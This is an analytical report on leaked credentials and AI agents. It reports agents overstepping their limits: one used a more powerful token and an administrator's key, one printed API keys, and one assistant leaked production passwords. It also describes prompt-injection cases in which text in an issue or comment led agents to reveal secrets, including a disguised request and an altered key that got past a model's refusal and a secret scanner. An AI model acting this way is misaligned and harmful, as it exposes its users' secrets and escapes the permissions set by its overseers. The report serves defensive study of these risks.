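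The team checked 200 flagged servers by hand and confirmed 192. They report no false negatives, but a sample of flagged servers can't contain any. Their definition of a leak is also broad. One example is a server that attaches its Brave Search key to an outgoing request, which is how programs normally use API keys. Chen and colleagues would not have counted a skill doing the same as a leak.

Most of the flagged servers write secrets to logs. The rule for printing or logging credentials flagged 1,110 of them, while the two rules for secrets that reach a tool result or an outgoing request flagged at most 53. The framework passes a skill's printed output to the model, but an MCP server returns its result separately from its log, so a logged key can stay on the machine that runs the server. Other programs on that machine can read the key, and so can an agent that opens the log to investigate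 an error. The study is therefore better evidence about careless logging than about keys that enter the context.

The gap between 12.4% for servers and 3.1% for skills is weak evidence that servers are worse. Chen and colleagues' automated analysis alone flagged 18.5% of their sample, and sandbox testing and review confirmed only one in six of those skills. The MCP study has no equivalent of the sandbox stage.

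### Three cases of prompt injection

Prompt injection can let an outsider extract secrets from an agent. Researchers have documented several cases in which an agent read an outsider's text while it had access to private data and a way to publish it.

In the 2025 GitHub MCP case, the agent published its user's private code in a public pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project. Shen and colleagues say the malicious instruction was in a file, while Ganesan reports that it was in an issue. In both accounts, nothing stopped data from moving from private repositories to public ones. Shen and colleagues add that a sandbox did not help because the agent carried out the attack with permissions it already had. Patching a single tool would not fix that, so the remedy is a token with narrower permissions.

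In April 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan and two colleagues from Johns Hopkins University disclosed "Comment and Control", a prompt injection attack that exposed credentials. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts jobs automatically when, for example, someone opens a pull request. The job's environment held API keys and access tokens, and the agent treated text in a title or comment as an instruction to reveal them. The secrets came back through GitHub itself, so the attacker needed no server of their own, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. A firewall that blocks unknown addresses would therefore not have stopped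 the attack.

How the vendors fixed the problem is harder to establish. According to Claw Times, a minor news site, The Register reported that all three paid the researchers a reward but none published a security advisory. If so, companies running older versions received no official warning.

The third case is more clearly documented. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which also runs the agent in GitHub's automated jobs. Anthropic had anticipated this kind of attack. When outsiders could trigger the agent, the tool that runs shell commands had no access to the job's secrets, and Anthropic also supported a sandbox for it. But the file-reading tool ran inside the main program, outside these protections, so it could open a system file that lists the program's environment variables, including the Anthropic API key.

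In a lab test, Microsoft used text of the kind an outsider could post in an issue to make the agent read that file. Two more safeguards then failed. The model did not refuse to reveal the key, because the request disguised its purpose, and GitHub's secret scanner did not recognize the key, because the agent had altered it slightly. Microsoft told Anthropic on April 29, 2026, and six days later Anthropic released version 2.1.128, which stops the file-reading tool from opening that file and others like it. But the key is still in the program's environment, so another tool with the same gap could expose it again.

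Microsoft therefore recommends a rule from Meta that an automated workflow should never combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The tax-fix agent combines all three. It reads bug reports that may quote customers' emails, holds the database password, and can push code. Removing any one would prevent this kind of theft but make the agent less useful.

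### Whether instructions or training are enough

*I leaked secrets* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article published that November, reports that a coding assistant admitted to leaking production passwords and HR tokens after reading entire configuration files across ten sessions. A missing configuration file apparently led the agent to collect all the variables on the computer. The evidence is thin because a model can confess to things it has no record of doing, and the story may come from a vendor, since TechRadar tags the article with a product from the security company NordLayer. The repetition is still plausible, because an agent that starts each session with no memory of the last one won't benefit from an earlier warning unless someone writes it into a file the agent reads every time.

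Developers often use such rules files, and *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested how well one works. The study gave four coding agents small programming tasks with a 278-word rules file, a neutral file of the same length, or no file, and switched off their permission prompts. In some tasks, the agent's assigned credential had expired, and a more powerful token was elsewhere in the repository. Without the file, the agent OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, used the more powerful token in all five runs. With the rules file, that token never reached the service. In one run, though, OpenCode took an administrator's token from a backup file and tried to use it for a destructive request, which a separate gate blocked.

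Five runs with one agent are too few to support a firm conclusion. Overall, the agents rarely tried to cross any of the boundaries, with three attempts in the runs without a file and two in the runs with the rules file. A mistake in the test script also put most of these runs behind the gate, so the study can't show how often the agents would have succeeded without it. In another run, with the neutral file, OpenCode listed its environment variables and printed four API keys that Dhuri had accidentally left there. The rules also lowered Codex's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, because it followed one that conflicted with its tasks.

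*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of a related failure, in which an agent enters a password on a fake login page. It gave seven models made-up account details and asked them to log in to real and fake versions of fictional services. The models leaked information in 19.9% to 76.7% of the fake cases. When the user's request sounded cautious, every model leaked less, but most also completed fewer legitimate logins. For GPT-5-mini, leaks fell by 50.5 percentage points and completed logins by 46.9. When the models were only sorting an inbox, the five commercial models given cautious wording leaked at most 3.1% of the time, but completed at most 4.2% of the legitimate tasks.

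Giving the models each service's official domain and telling them to compare it with the page's address worked better. Five of the seven models leaked less and completed more legitimate logins, and GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%. But many models checked only the domain name and submitted passwords over unencrypted connections. Nobody can write down every such check in advance, and an agent that finds a key in a test script's output has no official domain to compare it with.

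Training also helps, judging by how widely leak rates varied between models. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller and older model, had the highest. Newer models may do better still. But even the best of the seven leaked in about a fifth of the fake cases, and Microsoft's test shows that an attacker can phrase a request so that a trained refusal does not apply.

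Instructions and training can make a model less likely to run a script that prints a password, or to repeat the password afterward, but they can't keep a printed password from the model provider, because the framework sends the output before the model can respond to it. Tapwal and colleagues built PRISM to catch a model repeating a secret. When a model starts copying a key, it predicts each next piece of text with unusually high confidence, and PRISM uses this and other signs to interrupt it. In their test, no task leaked a secret with PRISM on. They also report that 89.3% of tasks passed through unchanged, which is hard to believe if 71.2% would have leaked without it.

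Chen and colleagues suggest acting earlier, by having the framework remove recognizable credentials from a script's output before it reaches the model. This filter would check the key in its original form, unlike GitHub's scanner in Microsoft's test. It would probably catch the connection string that the invoicing script prints, because connection strings have a standard format, but it could easily miss the password in that string if the script printed it on its own.

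## How long leaked credentials work and how soon they are abused

A leaked credential does harm only if someone abuses it before it stops working. The exposure window ends when the owner revokes the credential, the issuer cancels it or it expires. The attacker delay is the time from the leak to the first abuse. Suppose the tax-fix agent pushes the database password to a public repository at noon, and the company changes the password at 12:30. If the database accepts connections from the internet, a thief who finds the leaked password can use it to log in only until 12:30.

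The exposure window, or how long a leaked credential keeps working, is much easier to measure than the time until it is first abused. Researchers can test a leaked key every day, but the first abuse appears only in the victim's logs, which few victims publish.

### How long leaked keys keep working

The most direct measurement is in Leon's *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*. Truffle Security, where Leon works, collected 10,000 working keys in 9,399 files from GitHub's public feed of new commits between September 28 and October 17, 2023, and checked each key daily for 31 days. At the end, 74% still worked. Owners who revoked their keys mostly did so in the first three days.

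The study lasted only a month, which is too short to support the word "never" in its title. Its sample also includes only keys that worked when Truffle Security first tried them. Some issuers cancel leaked keys within seconds, and the sample may have missed those keys, so the share of all leaked keys that still work after a month is probably below 74%. The mix of leaked credentials has also changed since the study. GitHub turned on push protection by default a few months afterward, so a larger share of today's leaks are probably database passwords and other credentials that only their owners can revoke.

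GitGuardian followed a different group of keys for longer, retesting credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% in January 2026. The company writes that these keys have been exploitable for four years, though a key it confirmed in December 2022 would have been known to work for only about three years by the 2026 test.

The two results seem hard to reconcile at first. If keys kept failing at the rate Leon measured in the first month, the share still working after t days would be S(t) = 0.74^(t/31), which is about 3% after one year and less than 0.1% after two. Yet most of GitGuardian's keys still worked after two to three years, and only about 9% of the keys that worked in its first test had stopped working by its second. At 9% a year, half of the remaining keys would still work almost eight years later.

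So the chance that an owner revokes a key must fall steeply as the leak ages. Some owners notice and act within days, and the rest almost never act. The type of key also matters, as Truffle Security's 2026 study showed in the gap between npm tokens and PostgreSQL connection strings.

The results from the two samples don't match exactly. Starting from 74% after a month and losing 9% a year gives 57% to 62% in January 2025, well below the nearly 70% that GitGuardian found. Leon's keys entered the sample soon after they leaked, while GitGuardian's entered when the company confirmed them, so some may already have lasted past the first few days, when most revocations happen. GitGuardian also doesn't state how many keys it retested or of what types. These differences could explain a gap of 10 percentage points, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 3% and 70%.

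A third sample comes from Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live*. In fall 2025, the company scanned GitLab and Bitbucket, two smaller code hosts, and found more than 22,000 working secrets that developers had leaked over 16 years. It reported them to users and partner companies, but 80.9% still worked six months later.

| Sample | Starting point | Time to retest | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|
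| Leon, public GitHub | 10,000 newly leaked keys, fall 2023 | 31 days | 74% |
| Truffle Security, GitLab and Bitbucket | Over 22,000 keys of all ages, fall 2025 | Six months | 80.9% |
| GitGuardian, public GitHub | Keys confirmed as valid in 2022 | Two to three years | Nearly 70% |
| GitGuardian, the same keys | Keys confirmed as valid in 2022 | Three to four years | Just over 64% |

The GitLab and Bitbucket keys stopped working more than four times as fast as the old keys in GitGuardian's data. Truffle Security's warnings may explain the difference, but nobody can tell without a comparison group of owners who got no warning. Even after the warnings, about four in five keys still worked.

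These percentages apply only to credentials that worked when first checked, and most of the strings that scanners find fail that check. When GitGuardian scanned company-run GitLab servers and Docker registries that had been exposed to the internet by mistake, 12% of the secrets on GitLab and 15% of those in Docker images worked. The true shares may be higher, because many secrets cannot be checked live. Still, applying the 64% survival rate to all 28.6 million secrets that GitGuardian found in 2025 would greatly overstate the number that work.

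### Why owners leave leaked keys working

Revoking a key is usually quick, but finding out what will break takes longer. *Credential Rotation Blast Radius* (McDaniel, 2026) describes service accounts whose credentials sit in several repositories, two vaults and an old script that production still depends on, so revoking a credential immediately affects everything that still uses it. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells a map of such dependencies, but any shared password can cause this problem. In the bug-fix example, a nightly backup script might log in with the same database password as the invoicing program. If the company changes the password and updates only the invoicing program, the backups stop, and nobody may notice until someone needs one.

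Copies of leaked credentials turn up in places that are hard to search. GitGuardian lists build systems, container images and credentials shared with vendors, and says that many teams choose to "do nothing" because doing nothing doesn't break anything. Duplicated secrets made up 15.6% of the policy violations it flagged for customers of its governance product. Agents make the search harder by leaving more copies in transcripts and settings files. These copies don't cause anything to break when the company changes the credential, but if the company doesn't change it, any of them can leak it again.

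Vendors disagree about what an owner should do first. McDaniel advises answering eight questions before replacing a credential, including which programs use it, where its copies are and how to undo the change. Truffle Security tells owners to revoke a leaked key immediately, create a new one and then update their systems. For a key in a public GitHub repository, revoking first makes more sense, because nobody can trace every use of a shared credential in the few minutes before strangers start trying it. McDaniel's questions are most useful before a leak, when owners still have time to answer them.

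Many developers also think they have fixed a leak when they haven't. In more than half of the cases in which a developer took a leaked key off GitHub, Leon found that the key still worked. Truffle Security's later study used the repositories' histories to see what developers had tried:

| What the developer did | Share of repositories | Why the key still works |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.7% | Nobody revoked it |
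| Replaced the key in the file | 33% | The old version stays in the Git history |
| Deleted the repository or made it private | 2.3% | Others may already have copied the key |
| Rewrote the history to remove the key | 0.9% | The host keeps the old commit, and anyone with its ID can open it |

These shares add up to 99.9%, so they leave out developers who revoked their keys. They probably cover only the repositories whose secrets still worked, although Truffle Security presents the 63.7% as a share of all developers. If they do, closer to half of all developers did nothing. In 5.9% of repositories, a developer removed a hard-coded secret and later put one back. These repositories must overlap with the groups in the table.

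Deleting a repository can make matters worse, because the owner can no longer look up which key leaked. The developer who leaked a key also may not have permission to revoke it. Truffle Security gives the example of a service account whose credentials are locked in a vault that the developer can't manage.

Warnings do little when they reach the wrong person or nobody reads them. GitGuardian and Google compared a million leaked private keys with public logs of website certificates and found about 2,600 certificates that were still valid in September 2025. Anyone with one of those certificates' keys could have impersonated its website. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organizations, and fewer than 10% responded. It then contacted the certificate authorities, which issue the certificates, and they revoked all 2,600 or so.

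Issuers can do the same for other credentials if they learn of the leak. GitHub sends leaked keys to the services that issued them, and Truffle Security found that AWS keys on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those on GitLab and Bitbucket. No such service would revoke the invoicing program's database password if it leaked.

### How soon someone tries a leaked key

Meli and colleagues searched GitHub for leaked keys and found them a median of 20 seconds after they appeared, with times ranging from half a second to just over four minutes. Their search covered 99% of the files they were interested in, using one ordinary account and staying within GitHub's normal limits. Because the researchers ran the search themselves, it shows how quickly an attacker could have found keys in 2018 but not whether any attacker did.

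Researchers study how others search for leaked keys by planting keys themselves, usually canary tokens, which grant no access but alert their owner whenever someone tries them. Truffle Security put AWS canary tokens in one public repository each on GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. In the first hour, the tokens on GitHub received 43 hits and those on GitLab received two. Nobody tried the ones on Bitbucket in 48 hours. The company tells GitHub users that they have about five minutes before automated scanners pick up a key.

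In most of the attempts that Truffle Security recorded, the caller only asked AWS which account the key belonged to. Security companies checking for leaks do the same, so a hit doesn't necessarily mean abuse. The 43 hits may also have come from a handful of scanners. But some scanners recognize canary tokens and avoid them, so the lack of hits on Bitbucket doesn't prove that nobody was looking. The test used only one repository per host, so its ranking of the three hosts is more reliable than the exact numbers.

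An earlier experiment, ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024), also found little interest in GitLab. It lists 11 posts about similar tests, mostly on GitHub. On April 18, 2024, the author planted a working AWS key in a public GitLab project. Nobody abused the key in the following week, but neither GitLab nor AWS noticed it. GitLab's secret detection was off by default. The author then turned it on, along with an automatic response that GitLab sells only with its most expensive plan, and published a key again. AWS quarantined the key after 22 seconds, which blocks some of the riskiest actions but leaves the key working.

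The difference between hosts comes largely from how easily a program can follow new code. GitHub publishes a feed of public activity, which it delays slightly so that its own scanner can find leaked keys first, according to ramimac.me. Following new code on GitLab takes more work, because programs have to sort projects by recent activity. Bitbucket has no such filter, so a key leaked there may go unnoticed for longer. That gives the owner more time to revoke the key, but most of the GitLab and Bitbucket keys in Truffle Security's study still worked after six months.

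An automatic system can revoke a leaked credential before an outsider uses it. Truffle Security built one that scans each push to GitHub and revokes any working GitHub token it finds. In a demonstration, it revoked a token 12 seconds after the push, faster than any outside scanner the company saw in its planted-key test. A person who has to read an alert, find the right administrator and get permission will rarely finish in five minutes.

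### Attacks run by AI agents

In fall 2026, attackers began giving this work to AI agents. Several used ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing, or breaking into a system to find its weaknesses. The user states a goal in plain language, and a language model plans the steps and runs the tools. ARTEX's developer withdrew the original version in October, but modified copies are still circulating.

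Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published on November 5, reports that attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. An application uses such a secret to log in to a company's cloud account as itself, with no user present. Jones's *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (2026) reports that logins with these secrets, which still worked, began on October 28 and came from a single internet address. In one case, the attackers took data from storage accounts and from Azure Key Vault, where Microsoft's customers keep passwords and keys, so one leaked secret gave them access to a store of others.

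In one of these intrusions, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), the agent began taking data from Key Vault five minutes after it started searching GitHub. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's interface, and it corrected them about 28 seconds later without human help.

GitGuardian sponsored that article, and one of its employees wrote it. The article argues that the time between a leak and its first abuse is what has changed. The five-minute figure is not evidence for that, because it was measured from the start of the agent's search. The secret could have leaked that morning or several years earlier, and an old leak is quite possible given how long leaked keys survive.

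Other reports on ARTEX measure different intervals. The FBI warned in November that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* cites a case from Google in which an attacker went from a first compromised account to deep access in about four hours, and another that took 15 minutes. In its own tests, Tracebit, which sells decoys that detect intruders, gave agents limited access to a copy of a company's AWS account and timed how soon they touched a decoy.

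| Measurement | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meli and colleagues' search | The key appears on GitHub | The researchers find it | Median of 20 seconds |
| The Key Vault intrusion | The agent starts searching GitHub | It starts taking data | Five minutes |
| Intrusions in the FBI's warning | Initial targeting | Privileged access | Under three hours in some cases |
| Intrusions that Google investigated | First compromised account | Deep access | About four hours; 15 minutes in one case |
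| Tracebit's tests | The agent starts with limited access | It touches a decoy | Median of 1.5 to 12.6 minutes, depending on the model |

Only the first of these figures is measured from the leak, and it doesn't measure the time until an attack, so there is still no good estimate of how quickly agents abuse newly leaked keys.

For static credentials, an attacker's speed may matter less than these reports suggest. Nearly all the keys in Leon's sample would have worked for an attacker who tried them within minutes, and 74% would still have worked a month later because their owners had not disabled them. Acting within minutes instead of waiting a month would therefore have given the attacker about a third more working keys.

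Agents may make a bigger difference by finding secrets that simpler searches miss. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ больше не нужно учить взламывать. Он сам понимает, где искать пароли*, describes a test in which GitGuardian ran a version of ARTEX with a Claude Sonnet model and no secret scanner on an imitation GitHub repository containing nine fake secrets. GitGuardian ran it 15 times with five different prompts, some of which only asked for a general security assessment. In nine runs the agent looked for secrets, starting within 6 to 13 seconds, and each time it found eight of the nine secrets.

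The eight included a database password and an AWS key that a later commit deleted soon after it was added. The agent missed a secret in a commit that no longer belonged to any branch. Such commits remain when a developer rewrites a repository's history, so rewriting history, the rarest failed fix in Truffle Security's study, did hide a key from this agent, although the key would still have worked.

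The test is small, and a repository with nine planted secrets contains more secrets than most. In six of the 15 runs the agent never started searching, so its success rate over all runs was lower than the headline result. The model's safeguards also kept the agent from using the secrets it found, but the agents in the intrusions that Microsoft investigated did use stolen secrets. Agents' own accounts of their success need checking. Antipov notes that Amazon, which investigated campaigns to steal keys for AI services, could not confirm everything the attackers' agents had logged.

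The result matters for the invoicing program because its database password had some accidental protection. Simple scanners miss it, and a thief would have had to read the code to see what the string was for. An agent can read the code in many repositories, including old ones that nobody thought worth a person's time. If two-thirds of the working keys that leaked in 2022 still work, an agent could find usable keys in years of old leaks.

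Petty thieves are not the only people who want such tools. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused the program, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for breaking into telephone companies. Microsoft says the groups used it to speed up work they already did, which fits the view that agents are exploiting an old weakness rather than creating a new one.

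After an attacker logs in, the owner can still limit the damage by revoking the credential, if someone notices the intrusion. Tracebit's tests give some idea of how much time the owner has. The company ran AntiFox, a modified copy of ARTEX, 59 times with six language models in an account that contained nine traps. The agents touched one in every run, and for five of the six models the median time to the first touch was under five minutes. They reached an objective, such as protected data, in only 11 of these runs, compared with 58 of 60 runs without traps.

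Tracebit sells this kind of decoy, and it designed both the traps and the account. The median times to reach an objective, about 12 to 48 minutes, are also weak evidence because they cover only successful runs, and most models had just one or two. The traps were there to slow the agents down, so an attacker in an account without them could be much faster.

Still, in these tests the first alarm usually came several minutes before the agent reached its goal, and it identified the account the agent was using. A company could use those minutes to cut off that account. If the account belongs to the invoicing program and the nightly backups also depend on it, cutting it off will stop both. Someone has to know this and be willing to act on a single alert.

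## Orphaned and dormant accounts

Cutting off an account after an alert is easiest when someone at the company is responsible for it and knows what uses it. Orphaned accounts have no such person. Surveys often mix them with dormant accounts, which are unused, and with accounts whose credentials are merely years old.

An account can be old, orphaned or dormant without being the other two. A nightly backup script may log in with a six-year-old password, but it runs every night and the operations team may look after it. A contractor who leaves after a month can orphan an account that is new and busy. An account that a company uses only for its annual tax return counts as dormant for most of the year by a 90-day standard, although the company still needs it.

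| Condition | Meaning | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Orphaned | No current person or team is responsible for the account | A list of owners, checked against current staff |
| Dormant | The account works, but nothing has used it for a stated period | Login records |
| Old | The account's credential dates from years ago | The credential's creation date |

A key's age is easier to measure than its dormancy or ownership because cloud providers store its creation date. Checking for dormancy requires login records that go back far enough, and identifying owners requires a list that many companies never made. Most published figures are therefore about age, and a key can be old but still have an owner and be in use.

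### How an account loses its owner

Suppose the administrator who created the invoicing program's service account takes another job. The company disables her login on her last day because the personnel department reported that she was leaving. The service account belongs to a program, so it isn't on the department's list. Invoices keep going out, and nobody notices that the only person who knew the account's purpose has left.

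A year later, the company buys a new invoicing system and switches off the old program, so the account is now dormant as well as orphaned. When an employee's password expires, she can't log in and calls the help desk, which reminds the company that her account exists. Nothing tries to log in with an unused service account, so there is never a failed login that might prompt a review.

An administrator who finds the account in a list can't tell what would break without it, which is also why teams leave leaked keys working. She has little to gain from closing it, because her colleagues will know she caused the problem if the backups stop, but few people will blame her if a thief uses the account three years later. Disabling the account before deleting it makes a mistake easy to undo, but the account has to stay disabled through the longest gap between uses, which is a full year for a year-end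 job.

Agents further complicate an employee's departure. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* that the agents people build inside sales software and project trackers often run on employees' credentials. If the company disables such an employee's login, the agent may stop, and someone at least learns that it existed. But depending on the service, a token or API key she created for the agent may keep working after her login is gone.

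One agent can also leave several accounts behind. Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026) gives an example from Roy Katmor, who runs the security company Orchid. An agent that sets up new employees connects to the HR system, the login service, the ticketing system, payroll and internal applications. Each connection depends on an OAuth token, an API key, a service account or a borrowed human account. Katmor says that companies approve the agent and the tool they built it with, but leave these tokens, keys and accounts out of their usual reviews. Someone who deletes the agent may therefore leave its accounts open. Katmor recommends an inventory that starts with each agent's owner and purpose, which would at least give whoever shuts down the agent a list to work from.

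### Old keys in cloud accounts

The best data on old keys come from Datadog, which sells software for monitoring cloud systems and can read the keys' dates directly. Its *State of Cloud Security* (2026) covers thousands of its customers, with data mostly from September 2026. The report counts IAM users in Amazon's cloud (accounts that can hold long-lasting access keys), service accounts in Google's cloud and registered applications in Microsoft's Entra ID, but only those with at least one active key.

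Datadog found that 30% of the AWS users had a key more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023. The share rose from about 17% to 29% for Google Cloud service accounts. In Entra ID, it peaked at about 17% in 2024 and has since fallen to about 13%.

Earlier editions used a threshold of one year. The 2026 edition instead gives the share of identities with keys from the past year. Subtracting that share from 100% gives a figure roughly comparable to those in Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* for 2024 and Datadog (2025).

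| Identities with an active key | Key over one year old, 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (by subtraction) | Key over three years old, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS IAM users | 60% | 59% | 57% | 30% |
| Google Cloud service accounts | 62% | 55% | 59% | 29% |
| Entra ID applications | 46% | 40% | 34% | About 13% |

The subtraction works well for AWS because Datadog counts only each user's oldest key. A Google or Microsoft identity could have both a new key and an old one, so the true 2026 shares for those two providers may be higher.

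In AWS, the share of users with keys over a year old has hardly changed, while the share with keys over three years old has grown. If companies created keys at a steady pace and removed the same proportion every year, 57% over one year old would imply 0.57³, or about 19%, over three years old, but Datadog found 30%. As with leaked keys, companies seem less likely to remove a key once it is more than a year old.

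Part of the aging may be a side effect of better practice. Companies that move new programs to short-lived tokens create fewer static keys, so the keys they still have are older on average. This can't be the whole explanation, because 43% of the AWS users had keys created in the past year.

The 2024 edition is more useful for estimating how many keys are idle, which none of these figures measures. Over half of the AWS users with keys more than a year old had credentials that nobody had used for more than 90 days. That is at least 30% of all AWS users with an active key. The 2026 edition again describes such credentials as "unused" but gives no new figure. Datadog's customers pay for monitoring, so other companies may do worse.

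Microsoft's Azure creates long-lived keys by default for its AI services, and 97% of the organizations that Datadog observed using these services leave that setting unchanged. A developer whose agent authenticates another way may not know the keys exist.

### Violations and cleanups

In 2026, GitGuardian published data from customers of its product for managing machine identities. The product checks each secret against a set of policies and flags violations. Long-lived secrets made up 60.4% of the flagged issues, internal leaks 17%, duplicated secrets 15.6% and public leaks 5.2%.

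These figures are shares of issues, so they don't show what proportion of accounts had one. A company that breaks the rules with ten of its 10,000 credentials could have the same breakdown as one that breaks them with 9,000. A single password might also count more than once if it is both overdue for replacement and duplicated. GitGuardian says the long-lived secrets persisted well past their "expiration date", which must mean a deadline in the company's policy, since a credential that had technically expired would no longer work. GitGuardian concludes from these numbers that identities are "rarely retired". That may be true, but the breakdown has no category for dormant or orphaned accounts, and an overdue password can belong to an active program with an attentive owner.

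Microsoft's own cleanup shows how large the problem can become at a large company. *Securing our future* (2024) reported that by September of that year Microsoft had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants. A tenant is a separate directory of users and applications in Microsoft's cloud. By April 2025, Microsoft had removed another 550,000 tenants, for a total of 6.3 million.

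Microsoft had shut down 1.4 million unused applications by July 2026, according to its *Securing our future* (2026). If that total includes the earlier 730,000, the company shut down about 30,000 more a month over the following 22 months. These may have been part of an old backlog or may have fallen out of use more recently. The dormancy rate can't be calculated without the number of applications still running. Microsoft also enforces lifetimes for new test tenants, so closing one no longer depends on someone remembering it.

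### Dormant agents that outsiders can start

The most direct evidence about agents comes from Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. Based on each agent's last recorded run, about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days and 44% had not in 180 days (Pogorelec, 2026, *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*).

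The headline of the company's press release, Hackread's *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026), omits the 60-day threshold. The threshold matters because some agents run monthly or quarterly. An agent that runs once a quarter would count as dormant for about a third of the time, even if it never missed a run. The 180-day figure avoids that problem and, though still high, is a better estimate of how many agents people have abandoned. However, the sample consists of one security company's customers. Agents are also easy to build as experiments, so many of the idle ones may never have had a regular task.

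The dormant agents kept their stored credentials and connections. Arrakis also reports several figures for all the agents it examined, active ones included:

- 19% had API keys or tokens in their configurations that never expired.
- 70% connected to at least one service that Arrakis classes as sensitive. The category includes AI model services, which most agents need, so this figure reveals little about access to private data.
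- Of the agents with a sensitive connection, 99.4% had no verified data loss prevention (software that blocks sensitive data from leaving) on it. Some may have had protection that Arrakis couldn't verify.

The findings about triggers are more worrying. Many agents start when a request arrives at a particular web address, called a webhook. In a secure setup, the sender signs each request with a secret, and the receiver checks the signature before starting the agent. About a quarter of the dormant agents, or roughly 19% of all enabled agents, had a webhook that accepted unsigned requests from outside the company. In some cases, anyone who knew the address could start the agent. Other agents accepted requests from addresses they should have rejected, or accepted copies of earlier requests.

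Dormant agents don't seem much more exposed than others, since 22.9% of all the agents had at least one unsecured trigger, but active agents have users who may notice strange behavior. An idle service account is harmless until someone obtains its password. An outsider can start a dormant agent through an unsecured trigger without stealing any credential, and the agent then logs in with its own. An agent that only sends a fixed weekly report can do little harm, but one that treats the incoming text as instructions is open to prompt injection. Some of the agents could also pass work to a second agent with its own credentials, so an outsider might benefit from that agent's access too.

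Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says the access remains because "in most companies nobody owns" an agent that has fallen out of use. The study did not test this explanation, because it measured when agents last ran and not who was responsible for them. The explanation fits Postman's finding that few companies have a process for retiring agents.

### Two intrusions through neglected credentials

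In October 2023, intruders broke into Okta, which manages logins for other companies, and obtained credentials belonging to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Two days after discovering the attack, Cloudflare (2023) announced that its rapid response had kept customer information and systems safe. Cloudflare intended to replace every leaked credential.

*Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, explains that Cloudflare failed to rotate four credentials out of thousands, one service token and three service accounts, because it mistakenly believed they were unused. The token gave remote access to the servers that ran Cloudflare's wiki and bug tracker. One of the accounts had administrator rights in the bug tracker, another gave access to the source code system, and the third gave access to an isolated Amazon cloud environment.

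The intruder began trying these credentials on November 14, 27 days after the Okta breach. Cloudflare could have prevented the intrusion by rotating them in that time. The intruder read wiki pages and bug reports, including some about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. It also viewed 120 code repositories and copied 76 of them to a server it could reach. Cloudflare assumed that the intruder had stolen those 76.

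Cloudflare did not notice the intruder until November 23, when the intruder added one of the service accounts to an administrator group and triggered an automatic alert. The security team disabled that account 35 minutes later. By then the intruder had used it to create another account that looked like an ordinary employee's, and the team took another 48 minutes to find it. Cloudflare found no sign that the intruder had reached customer data or its global network. Even so, the company replaced more than 5,000 credentials and spent over a month on the cleanup.

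Cloudflare mistakenly believed these accounts were dormant and left them alone for that reason. That belief should have made revocation easier, because revoking an unused account's credential breaks nothing. Rotating nearly all of the credentials wasn't enough. Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, Cloudflare rotated 99.8% of them.

A similar intrusion at Microsoft began the same month. Microsoft (2024) attributes it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group broke into an old test tenant by password spraying, or trying a few common passwords on many accounts. The account it got into had no multifactor authentication, so a correct password was enough to log in.

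Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes how the intruders then found an old OAuth application, made for testing, that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They created more applications and a new user account to approve them. Then they used the test application to give their applications a role with access to employees' mailboxes. They read email from senior leaders and from the cybersecurity and legal teams before Microsoft detected them on January 12, 2024.

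That month, Microsoft said there was no evidence that the intruders had reached its source code. By March, Microsoft had found that they were trying to use secrets from the stolen email and had accessed some of its source code repositories, according to an update quoted in *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard* (Dissent, 2024).

Microsoft calls both the tenant and the application "legacy", which shows that they were old but not that they were dormant or orphaned. Their age was a risk in itself because Microsoft had tightened its rules without applying them to everything that already existed. The company says its current policies would require multifactor authentication if the same team set up the tenant today. An account that has an owner and is used daily can still have weak settings from the year it was created.

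### How unused identities accumulate

A small change in how fast a company retires identities greatly changes how many it eventually has. Suppose a company creates 100 agent identities a month and retires a fixed share r of its total each month. The total stops growing at 100/r, when the company retires as many identities as it creates. That total is 2,000 if the company retires 5% a month and 10,000 if it retires 1%.

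The difference takes years to appear. Starting from zero, the number of identities after t months is (100/r) × (1 − (1 − r)^t).

| Time since the start | 5% retired each month | 1% retired each month |
|---|---|---|
| One year | About 920 | About 1,140 |
| Five years | About 1,910 | About 4,530 |
| Ten years | About 2,000 | About 7,010 |
| Eventually | 2,000 | 10,000 |

After a year, the careless company has only about 24% more identities than the careful one, and most companies have not used agents long enough to reach the later rows. A low count today is therefore weak evidence that a company retires its agents properly.

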